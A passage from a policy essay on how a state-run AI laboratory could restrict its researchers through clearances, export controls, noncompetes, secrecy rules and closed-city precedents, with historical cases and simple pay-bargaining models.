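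The government already had much of the same information in 1943, and Army security officers distrusted Oppenheimer then too, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered them to clear him because he was "absolutely essential to the project". By 1954 the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed, existed and other people could improve it. Politics had also changed, so his lower value to the government only partly explains the different decision. Still, a researcher who feels safe because the laboratory needs them should expect to lose that protection when it no longer does.

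Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, but the commission did not change its decision. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

### Deemed exports and the order of June 2026

Most foreign researchers at American AI companies have no clearance to lose, but export law can still cut off their access. Under US regulations, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). If an Indian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa opens a file of controlled source code, the law treats the company as if it had sent the file to India.

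Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that chipmakers, aerospace companies and universities have worked under this rule for decades. An employer that needs a license must apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work while officials consider the application. Exceptions cover some technology for nationals of partner countries, but none applies to Chinese nationals.

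The deemed-export rule doesn't apply to permanent residents, because it treats them as Americans, but they still can't normally get a clearance. A green card would therefore protect a researcher at a private laboratory from the rule, but it normally wouldn't let them continue if the state took over the laboratory and classified its work.

The order that made Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable in June 2026 relied partly on this rule. *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (News Times, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei on June 12, three days after the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a license before letting any "foreign person", wherever located, have either model, and he included deemed exports in the requirement. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*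 (Chow, 2026) describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for all customers. Its foreign employees lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped to build.

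Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Anthropic understood that the immediate cause was a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and maintained that other public models could find the same software flaws. Neither explanation involved misconduct by a foreign employee.

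The government relented in two steps. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as approved organizations and their foreign staff, to use Mythos again without a license. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he kept the right to change his mind. On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had by then trained a new filter against the reported technique, and that it also promised officials earlier access to future models.

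Whether the order was legal is still uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the idea that someone who asks a model a question and reads the answer has received controlled technology, since they never see the code or the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But the article accepts that giving an employee direct access to the weights probably does count. So the best legal argument against the order would help Anthropic's customers more than the foreign researchers who build its models.

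Those researchers could do little about the order. Anthropic negotiated for them, and had a strong commercial reason to, because its customers had lost the models too. A foreign researcher could also have looked for work at OpenAI or Google, whose models the order didn't cover. A single state laboratory would offer neither protection. The State of AI reports that even in June, people at other companies worried that the same rule would reach them. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of all US laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

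Such a ban would affect a large part of the workforce, but the companies don't publish numbers, so nobody outside them knows exactly how large. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share who are legally foreign must be lower, because the estimate includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and some Americans who studied abroad. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reports that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals and suggests that frontier companies might be unable to operate under a general ban.

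### The NSA and code-breaking research

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the US government, may soon decide who can do one kind of AI research at private companies. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they thought they could plausibly break it with enough computing power, though they had not yet done so. The administration asked them to pause.

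VandeHei could not tell whether all of them did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One of the two people said that Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's research nearly stopped in November.

The NSA has also sent the companies proposed rules under which people in the AI industry would need a government clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. If they became binding, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

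The proposals could create a single gatekeeper for one field without nationalizing any company, much as the government's release reviews already do for finished models. But this gatekeeper would also decide who may do the work. If the rules covered the whole industry, a cryptographer who lost a clearance would immediately be unable to work in the field at any American company.

Foreign cryptographers would be even worse off. One of the Reuters sources said the government might classify some of these researchers' own work and then forbid them to look at it. They would be of little use to their employer in that field, but they would still remember what they had found, and a laboratory abroad might be glad to hire them.

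Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of the sources said Anthropic lost nearly two months to the pause, and noted that some estimates place Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. But Altman said the government was right to decide how companies do such work and who sees the results. He called encryption a special case, and the argument for secrecy there is fairly good, because a published weakness could expose bank transfers and private messages before anyone could replace the old codes. That reasoning would be harder to apply to research on, say, how to train models more cheaply.

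### Vetting fewer people more carefully

The security case for checking some researchers is strong. An employee who can copy a model's weights could give a foreign government the product of an enormous training run. Employees also use unreleased models that are more capable and less restricted than the public versions, and could get weapons-related information from them. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' code-breaking work, VandeHei reports, and the companies currently police their own security.

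Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality shrinks American research and speeds up China's. Simon would instead keep education and basic research open and put safeguards around clearly defined sensitive areas.

Just Security's proposal is more detailed and bases the checks on what each person could do. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test models for weapons and hacking abilities would also answer questions about travel to countries of concern and about continuing contacts and financial ties there. The few who could move raw weights or turn off a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, with continuous monitoring and standards adapted from security clearances. Companies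 would also log employees' prompts to internal models and the responses.

A light check would be far better than a ban for the typical foreign researcher. In the example, a researcher adds 10 and a replacement is worth 3. If a ban on using frontier models cut the researcher's contribution to 4, and the best other job was worth 1, the researcher and the employer would gain nothing by staying together, and pay would fall to 1. Any foreign laboratory willing to pay more could then hire the researcher. A light check would leave the researcher's contribution at 10 and pay at 4.

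The proposal does less for people who need the most access. Just Security suggests that the government could do some of the vetting, keep sensitive findings to itself and give the laboratory only a recommendation. This would solve a problem, since a California law can require employers to show people the reports that outside investigators write about them, and counterintelligence officers don't want suspects to read their files. But a researcher who failed such a check might never learn why, and couldn't easily tell whether the reason was a security concern or punishment for raising an objection. US policy is also to deny Chinese nationals licenses for military technical data, so some would remain shut out whatever their contacts and conduct.

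## Checking noncompete clauses and secrecy obligations

Researchers who leave with a clean security record have usually made promises that still apply afterward. A noncompete clause bars them from working for a competitor for a set time. A secrecy obligation doesn't stop them from taking another job, but it limits what they can use there, what they can show to get hired, and what they can say about the old one.

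Suppose an engineer has found a way to train a model with half the usual chips. A noncompete alone would make the engineer wait a year before joining a rival. If bound only by a secrecy obligation, the engineer could join immediately but couldn't use the method there, or even prove that they had found it. Researchers at private laboratories in California usually have only the secrecy obligation. A state laboratory would probably rely on secrecy too, but its rules could be much broader.

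### Noncompete law in the United States and Britain

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872. *Business and Professions Code Section 16600* (2024) voids any contract by which "anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business", with a few exceptions. An amendment in force since January 2024 requires courts to apply this to employment noncompetes, however narrow. A companion law, *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, extends the ban to contracts signed in other states and makes it a civil violation for an employer to try to enforce a void contract.

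An engineer who signed a noncompete in Texas could therefore move to San Francisco and ask a California court to ignore it. A Texas court might still side with the old employer. A year after the law took effect, Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, noted that no California appeals court had ruled on how far the law reaches.

Even in California, a court can keep someone out of a particular job to protect trade secrets. The engineer Anthony Levandowski downloaded thousands of files before leaving Google's self-driving car project, and in 2017 a federal judge barred him from working on laser sensors at Uber. But that order required a lawsuit and evidence about the files, whereas a valid noncompete applies to everyone who signed it.

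Most other states enforce noncompetes to some degree, and an attempt to ban them nationally has failed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, adopted a rule in April 2024 that would have voided nearly all of them. A federal judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect, ruling that Congress had not given the agency the power to make it. After a change of administration, the FTC dropped its appeal in *Ryan, L.L.C. versus Federal Trade Commission* (2025) on September 5, 2025, and the appeals court dismissed the case three days later. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the FTC's new chairman accepted that noncompetes "can be pernicious" but promised to pursue individual employers instead. The day before his statement, the agency had acted against one, Gateway Pet Memorial Services.

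British courts enforce a noncompete if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. The previous government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but, according to the law firm Blake Morgan, took no legislative action before the 2024 election. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the present government opened a consultation in November 2025 on options ranging from a time limit to a complete ban. The Competition and Markets Authority's February 2026 response, *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts*, favored a ban below a certain salary and a time limit above it. Under that plan, a well-paid AI researcher could still face a noncompete, but a shorter one.

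Google DeepMind uses longer restrictions in Britain. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes researchers who must wait months before joining a rival such as OpenAI or Microsoft. Some senior people get a year of "garden leave", during which the company pays them not to work.

These restrictions have delayed departures more than they have prevented them. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to the research firm Zeki (Fortune, 2026). The figures do not separate British staff from DeepMind's employees in California, where the company couldn't enforce a noncompete.

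Garden leave costs a researcher little money, so it does not make a threat to leave much less credible. It mainly reduces the harm to the old laboratory, which pays a year's salary for no work so that the researcher's knowledge is a year old when they start a new job. A year is longer than jhallard's estimate of American laboratories' lead over Chinese ones.

An unpaid noncompete costs the researcher more. In the running example, a researcher with a rival offer of $6 million a year earns $6.5 million. Suppose a noncompete forces anyone who leaves to spend a year in a job worth $1 million before going to the rival. Leaving would then be worth an average of $4.75 million a year over four years, and pay under the Nash formula would be about $5.9 million a year.

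### What happened to pay when states banned noncompetes

Noncompetes are common in technical work. *Noncompete Agreements in the U.S. Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) reports on a 2014 survey of 11,505 people in the American labor force. About 18 percent were working under a noncompete, and 38 percent had agreed to one at some point. In computer and mathematical jobs, 35 percent had one. Employers used noncompetes nearly as often in states that would not enforce them, perhaps because a clause can discourage people from leaving if they don't know it is void.

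Only 10 percent of workers with a noncompete had tried to negotiate over it. Nearly a third first heard of it after accepting the job, when they had less room to refuse. Those who knew beforehand earned 9.7 percent more than similar people with no noncompete, but those who found out afterwards earned no detectable premium and were less satisfied with their jobs. Starr and colleagues caution that these are correlations, and employers who give early notice may simply be better employers.

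In a state takeover, the whole staff would receive new terms after they had already taken the job. The government could make a noncompete or a stricter secrecy agreement a condition of staying. People who joined later could at least compare the terms with those of other careers before accepting.

Legal changes give better evidence about cause and effect. Oregon banned noncompetes for hourly workers in 2008. Lipsitz and Starr found in *Low-Wage Workers and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* that the ban raised these workers' wages by 2 to 3 percent on average. If about one hourly worker in seven had a noncompete and only those workers gained, their wages would have risen by 14 to 21 percent. Lipsitz and Starr think the true figure is lower, since other workers probably gained too. The average increase grew gradually, reaching 6 percent after five years, according to the University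 of Maryland's Smith School of Business, where Starr works.

Hawaii offers a closer comparison for AI researchers because its July 2015 noncompete ban applied only to technology businesses. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared Hawaii's technology workers with the state's other workers and with technology workers elsewhere. The ban raised the rate at which technology workers left their jobs by about 11 percent and the pay of new hires by about 4 percent. Average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7 percent, which makes sense because the law didn't change existing contracts.

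Hawaii is a small and isolated state, so Balasubramanian and colleagues also used employment records from 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job in a state with average enforcement, technology workers had held 8 percent fewer jobs than comparable workers in a state without enforcement, and had earned 4.6 percent less in total. Those who started in stricter states were also more likely to move to another state while staying in the same industry, possibly to escape the clause. A federal restriction would apply in every state, so researchers could not escape it by moving to another one.

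Newer studies have similar findings. Matthew Johnson, Kurt Lavetti and Michael Lipsitz studied changes in state law and found that stricter enforcement of noncompetes lowered earnings and movement between jobs, even for some workers across the state border. The Competition and Markets Authority cites a 2024 study by Young, which found that Austria's 2006 ban on noncompetes for lower-paid workers led more of them to move to better firms and higher pay. But *Locked In?* mentions research in which doctors with noncompetes earned more in states that enforce them strictly, perhaps because employers invest more in people who can't take clients or secrets to a competitor.

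None of these estimates can be applied to a single state employer, because they measure the effect of temporarily barring workers from joining competitors, and a state monopoly would have no domestic competitors.

### What a noncompete would add to a state monopoly

A state laboratory's noncompete would mainly keep former staff out of foreign laboratories, universities and new companies. If the government had already reserved most of the computing power, barring them from start-ups would add little. Barring them from foreign or academic research would remove the two options most likely to appeal to people who want to stay close to the frontier.

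Suppose an allied laboratory offers the researcher a job worth 2, and the best job outside AI research is worth 1. Without a noncompete, the single employer pays 4.5 under the Nash formula, and the researcher loses 2.5 by leaving. If a noncompete rules out the allied laboratory, pay falls to 4 and the loss from leaving rises to 3. Under the outside option principle, pay would be 5 with or without the noncompete, but the noncompete would raise the loss from leaving from 3 to 4. In both cases, the noncompete would leave the researcher with fewer objections worth resigning over.

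Congress could impose such a noncompete even on researchers in California, because valid federal law overrides state law. The court that struck down the FTC's rule found that the agency lacked authority, and its decision would not stop Congress from legislating on noncompetes.

Without a new statute, whether state limits on noncompetes applied would depend largely on who legally employed the researchers. States generally can't regulate how a federal agency deals with its own staff, but ordinary state employment laws often apply to federal contractors, such as a university or company that runs a laboratory for the government. In *United States v. Washington* (2022) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that treated federal contractors worse than other employers, but California's noncompete ban treats all employers alike. Private companies under government direction would probably remain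 subject to the ban too, unless a federal law or order said otherwise.

A government would also have to explain what its noncompetes protected. Courts usually accept noncompetes that protect a business interest, but a laboratory with no competitors and perhaps no customers might struggle to show one. The government would more likely cite national security. Enforcing a noncompete abroad would be even harder. A French judge would have little reason to help the United States stop a Paris laboratory from employing an American, though the United States could withhold the person's deferred pay or prosecute them when they returned.

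Some former US intelligence staff already face a legal restriction similar to a noncompete clause. In 2019 Reuters reported that former employees of the National Security Agency had worked for the United Arab Emirates on a hacking operation whose targets included dissidents and Americans. Congress later barred people who had held certain intelligence posts from doing related work for any foreign government for 30 months afterward. The ban is permanent for a short list of governments that includes China's and Russia's. It also covers work for companies that a foreign government controls or mostly finances, if the work concerns security, intelligence or the military. Violators can go to prison for up to five years, although the Director of National Intelligence can grant exceptions.

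These rules would not cover most AI researchers unless Congress extended them or placed the laboratory inside an intelligence agency. Even then, researchers could still join an ordinary private company in Paris or Seoul. The rules could bar them for 30 months from a job involving military work at a laboratory funded mostly by an allied government.

### Secrecy that lasts for life

Everyone who receives a US security clearance signs a secrecy agreement with no end date. Many people with access to intelligence also agree to prepublication review, which requires them to submit writing to the government for approval before publishing it. This requirement can last for life and can cover novels and opinion columns as well as technical papers.

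The case that settled the government's power to enforce this duty concerned Frank Snepp, a CIA analyst who was in Saigon when it fell in 1975. When he joined the agency, he promised to publish nothing about it without approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a harsh account of the American evacuation, without submitting it for review. The government sued him for breaking the promise and did not argue that the book contained classified information.

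In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government without hearing oral argument. It let the government take everything Snepp had earned from the book and left in place an order that he submit his future writing about the agency for review. Under the decision, a former employee can lose the income from a book even if it reveals no secrets. In 2020, a federal court awarded the government more than $5 million from Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, for a memoir and speeches that he had not submitted.

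A federal appeals court held in *McGehee v. Casey* (1983) that the CIA can remove only properly classified material, so its reviewers can't cut a passage merely because it is embarrassing. But a slow review may do as much damage as a refusal if a researcher wants to stop a decision that will be made before the review ends. Five former officials challenged the review system over its delays and vague standards, and lost in an appeals court in 2021. One of them had waited more than seven months for approval of a book about interrogation.

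A state takeover would also loosen the limits on ordinary classification. Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. Much of a private laboratory's research doesn't meet that condition. Once the government owned the laboratory, officials could classify its training methods if they judged that disclosure would harm national security.

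Nuclear weapons have a stricter rule. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 successor, information about how to design them is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out independently. In 1979 the government used this rule to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, which a journalist had assembled largely from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. No higher court has decided whether the rule is constitutional when applied to a private person's own ideas.

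Congress has passed no such law for AI. If it did, secrecy would function as a noncompete. Even if a researcher left every file behind at a state laboratory and started afresh at a university, any new result in the same field would be secret as soon as they found it. The university would need approved buildings and staff with security clearances, and the researcher couldn't publish.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is narrower. When someone applies for a patent, defense agencies can ask the patent office to order the invention kept secret. The order lasts up to a year, and officials can renew it indefinitely. More than 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, some on inventions the government had not funded. The inventor can claim compensation but may go to prison for disclosing the invention. An order could ruin a start-up that needed a patent to attract investors. It would matter less to most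 AI researchers, who don't need a patent to use a training method.

### How secrecy weakens a threat to leave

Secrecy makes it harder for a researcher to get a good offer elsewhere, because a new employer can't see what the person did. Suppose one in four of the people leaving a state laboratory is outstanding and would be worth 2 to a software company, while the rest would be worth 1. If the company can examine their work, it offers each person what they are worth, but if it can't tell them apart, it offers everyone the average, 1.25. With this lower outside offer, an outstanding researcher's pay at the state laboratory falls from 4.5 to about 4.1, and their loss from leaving rises from 2.5 to nearly 2.9.

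The other three gain a little because the company can't tell that they are ordinary. But outstanding people would be less inclined to leave for 1.25, and if they stayed, employers would learn to offer leavers only 1. Secrecy is therefore most effective at keeping the people whose departure would do the most harm.

Researchers who cannot describe their secret work can still give a new employer some evidence of their ability. Having worked at a selective laboratory is itself a recommendation, and older scientists have publications from before they joined. Former colleagues can vouch for someone's ability without describing the project, and employers can set their own tests. A young researcher who went straight from university into secret work would have the least to show.

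Private laboratories already impose some of this burden. DeepMind lost staff around the same time that it tightened its rules on publishing research, and Zeki's researchers told Fortune that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The timing alone doesn't prove that the rules drove people away, because rivals were also offering enormous sums.

Secrecy also limits how useful a researcher can be to a new employer. Under ordinary trade-secret law, people can take their general skills to a new job but not their old employer's specific secrets, and the line between the two is often disputed. For example, a researcher who remembers that a method failed will avoid it at the new job, even without copying any files. If the earlier work was classified, a cautious employer might keep the researcher away from the whole subject, because a mistake could lead to a criminal investigation.

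Third, secrecy rules reduce researchers' influence over how the state uses AI. In the earlier example, the single employer loses 3 when a researcher leaves, so it would accept any demand that made it lose less than that. If the researcher could also explain the resignation in public, the government might face hearings, bad publicity and further resignations. If these added 2 to its loss, it would accept demands that made it lose up to 5. A secrecy rule that hid the reasons would bring the limit back to 3, even if pay and the researcher's freedom to quit stayed the same.

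Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union. He rebutted the accusation but agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, and they heard only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His resignation therefore could not start a debate among them about whether to leave too, and nobody can know whether an open explanation would have persuaded others to follow him.

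Alex Turner explained his resignation from Google DeepMind in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a long public account of his attempts to stop the company's AI deal with the Pentagon. He describes having lunch with Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and says managers gave assurances that Google would not give in, but it then quietly signed the deal. Readers can judge his reasons and compare them with what Google said. In a secret project, even the existence of such a deal might be classified.

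A researcher leaving such a project could still announce that they had resigned over something they could not discuss, and people who already trusted them might take that seriously. But officials could reply that the researcher had misunderstood the program, and the researcher could not lawfully produce the evidence.

### Promises not to criticize the employer

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it. Some versions forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing vested shares, which for many were worth far more than their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to give up about $1.7 million.

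Altman apologized the day after the first report and maintained that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees it would not take back their vested shares and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his shares. The following month, he and other current and former AI company employees published a letter asking for a right to warn the public about risks.

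OpenAI had reasons to back down quickly that a single state employer would lack. It was competing for recruits, who could read the news and choose Anthropic or Google instead. Its threat also depended on few people knowing about it, and became embarrassing once it was public. A government's secrecy rules are already public, and the courts support them.

The same dispute arose at Google DeepMind in 2026. After two of its researchers resigned in October over the company's military work, British colleagues checked their contracts and found a lifelong ban on criticizing the company, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026) reports that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause.

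Google said it did not plan to enforce the ban against people who had left, and it has dropped the clause from new contracts but not from existing ones. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes an employee who thought the only purpose of an unenforceable clause was "to basically intimidate people". Starr's finding that employers use void noncompetes makes that plausible. Few people want to pay for a lawsuit against Google to find out whether it would enforce the clause.

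State secrecy restricts opinions less than these contracts do. Someone who has left a secret government program can call it reckless or immoral, provided they reveal nothing classified and submit the text for review if required. OpenAI's agreement would have forbidden former employees to say the same of the company, even if every supporting fact was public. But a former official who can give only an opinion will struggle to persuade anyone who doesn't already agree.

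### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients, but they do not give employees a general right to object publicly to their employer's actions.

Whistleblowers at private laboratories have recently gained more protection. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers employees who manage the most serious safety risks at large AI developers. It protects them when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to state or federal authorities, or to managers with power to act, and the company can't use a contract to prevent these reports. Other employees have California's general protection for reporting violations of law. A federal trade-secrets law also protects people who confidentially give information to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

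In a state laboratory, however, the federal officials who received the report would work for the employer. California's rules would not bind a federal agency, though they might bind a contractor.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who disclose information they reasonably believe shows a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste of money, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A separate law gives most employees of federal contractors similar protection. Neither law covers the main intelligence agencies, where narrower rules let staff report to supervisors, inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress.

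The 1989 law, as amended, protects a complaint about a lawful policy decision only if the employee reasonably believes the complaint reveals one of the listed wrongs. The procedure for taking an "urgent concern" about intelligence work to Congress also excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A researcher who discovered that officials were using a model for illegal surveillance could report it, but one who thought a legal autonomous weapon was a terrible mistake would have no protected complaint unless they could show that it posed a specific danger to the public.

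Whether a federal employee can go to the press depends on the kind of secret. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that the government planned to remove marshals from some long flights during a hijacking alert. The agency fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal whistleblower law could protect him. The law doesn't cover disclosures that a statute prohibits, but only the agency's own regulations had prohibited his.

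MacLean's information was sensitive but not classified. The 1989 law does not protect anyone who gives classified information to a reporter, however serious the wrongdoing it reveals, and that person can be prosecuted under the Espionage Act. Whether a researcher who saw a danger could lawfully tell the public would therefore depend on whether the government classified the laboratory's work or only restricted it by regulation.

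## Checking whether staff may leave at all: closed cities, job freezes and travel bans

Secrecy rules and clearances can make resigning harder, but they still allow it. Governments have sometimes gone further and kept scientists and other workers in place with fences, permits, draft notices or the threat of prison. This section compares these cases by who could quit, what they lost by leaving, what they got for staying, and whether any of them gained influence over how the state used their work.

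### Los Alamos

Scientists had the most bargaining power over Los Alamos before they arrived. General Groves wanted a military laboratory with the scientists serving as officers. Oppenheimer was willing, but many of the people he was trying to recruit were not. The physicist Robert Bacher accepted a job on the condition that his acceptance letter would also count as his resignation from the day the laboratory became military. Groves backed down. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* notes that he reserved the right to militarize the laboratory later, but he never did. The recruits could credibly threaten to stay away because they already had important war work elsewhere, and the laboratory couldn't open without them.

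One fence surrounded the town and another surrounded the technical buildings. For the first year and a half, residents could not travel outside a small area or meet outside acquaintances, except on laboratory business or in an emergency. Starting in December 1943, censors read personal mail. Many of the scientists had asked for official censorship because they suspected someone was already secretly opening their letters.

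The laboratory set pay by fixed rules. It paid some scientists according to their degrees and years of experience, and others what they had earned before. It froze nearly all salaries above $400 a month, and nobody could get a promotion until officials approved a system of raises in February 1944. But because other employers also wanted technicians, the laboratory had to pay them the going rate, and some earned more than the young scientists who ranked above them.

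Civilians could still quit Los Alamos. The physicist Edward Condon, one of the laboratory's first senior administrators, left in May 1943 after a few weeks, largely because of the security rules. Leaving was riskier for young men, who might lose their exemption from the draft, and the average age of the scientific and technical staff was under 30. That risk could discourage them from resigning even though the government didn't forbid it.

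Some of the Los Alamos staff were soldiers and could not quit. Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973) explains that the Army formed the Special Engineer Detachment in October 1943 to keep drafted employees at the laboratory and to supply other trained people. From February 1944, the War Department refused to exempt its contractors' employees under 22 from the draft, so the Army drafted the laboratory's youngest specialists and assigned them back to the laboratory.

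The detachment had 1,823 men by October 1945. They worked beside civilians but could not have family housing, and the Army sometimes suspended their leave. A staff sergeant's base pay was $96 a month, plus food and lodging. The civilian scientists, who could leave, pressed the Army to promote the soldiers, with some success.

The Manhattan Project, the most secret American program of the war, coped with constant resignations. Most people on the wider project were construction and factory workers. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) reports that resignations outnumbered dismissals by two to one among construction workers at Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee. According to the same blog, the whole project hired about 610,000 people, and more than 560,000 had left by December 1946, many of them when construction finished or the war ended.

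### How Joseph Rotblat left

Rotblat's resignation over the purpose of the bomb was much more unusual. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Rotblat belonged to the British team and could return to a university post in Liverpool, so he had a better outside option than a young American who might face the draft.

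Rotblat still had to ask for permission to leave. He recalls in the *Rotblat Account* that the security officers' file on him alleged a plan to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos admitted that the file was worthless, but Rotblat had broken one security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. According to the New York Review of Books, officials kept him silent by threatening to arrest him if he told colleagues why he was leaving. On his journey home, a box of all his research notes and letters disappeared from a train between Washington and New York, and he never got it back.

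Rotblat later asked why others had stayed. The most common reason they gave was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work. These are one man's recollections, written about 40 years later, but they suggest that not many more scientists would have resigned if they had been free to leave.

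The elected town council at Los Alamos won self-service laundries, a play area for children and lower rents for some apartments, but the scientists gained little influence over the use of the bomb. In July 1945 Leo Szilard, a physicist at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, collected about 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer kept the petition from circulating at Los Alamos, and President Truman probably never saw it. The government consulted four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, but they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

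Scientists had more success after the war, when they could leave and speak more freely. In 1945 and 1946 they lobbied against a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and helped persuade Congress to create a civilian commission instead.

### The Soviet closed cities

A closed city is a settlement around a secret workplace that people need official permission to enter, live in or leave. The Soviet Union built ten for its nuclear weapons program, starting in the 1940s, and left them off public maps. Arzamas-16, where scientists designed the bombs, took its code name from a town about 75 kilometers away.

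Recruitment to the Soviet bomb project was only partly voluntary. Graduates owed the state several years in a job it chose, so the project could take promising students straight from university. Established scientists had a little more room to refuse. Andrei Sakharov, who later helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, turned down two offers of nuclear work in 1946 and 1947. In 1948 the government assigned him to a hydrogen bomb group under his supervisor, Igor Tamm, without asking him. When Tamm objected to moving Sakharov to Arzamas-16, the official in charge took a telephone call and reported that Lavrenty Beria, who ran the bomb project and had run the secret police, was asking them to agree. Sakharov moved in 1950.

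In the early years, residents generally could not leave the zone even for a holiday. The rules eased in the mid-1950s, but visitors still needed permits and few weapons scientists went abroad. Changing employers would not have taken a scientist out of the state's reach. According to *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the central government funded the Academy of Sciences, which ran most basic research, and its institutes received the money in block grants. There were no fellowships that a dissatisfied scientist could take elsewhere.

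The state compensated people well for this loss of freedom. Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, in January 1946 that the country could afford to let several thousand people live very well, with country houses and cars. After the first successful test in 1949, the leading scientists received large cash prizes, houses and free travel within the Soviet Union. Ordinary residents of the closed cities got better apartments, schools and food than people outside them.

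The historian Kate Brown, in *Plutopia* (2013), compares Ozyorsk, a closed city in the Urals that made plutonium, with Richland, which housed workers from the American plutonium plant at Hanford. Brown argues that people in both towns accepted surveillance and health risks partly because they lived better than their neighbors. Richland had no fence, but the government owned the houses and kept them for people who worked at the plant or served the town, so a plant worker who quit had to move out. Many Ozyorsk residents wanted to keep their fence after the Soviet Union collapsed because it kept out crime and strangers.

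Good housing can discourage researchers from leaving as much as a travel ban does. Suppose a state laboratory pays a researcher $4 million a year and the best other job is worth $1 million, so leaving costs the researcher $3 million a year. If a travel ban cuts the value of the other job to $0.5 million, leaving costs $3.5 million. It also costs $3.5 million if the laboratory instead adds a house and schools worth $0.5 million a year to the researcher. The researcher is better off with the house, but in both cases has less reason to resign over a weapon.

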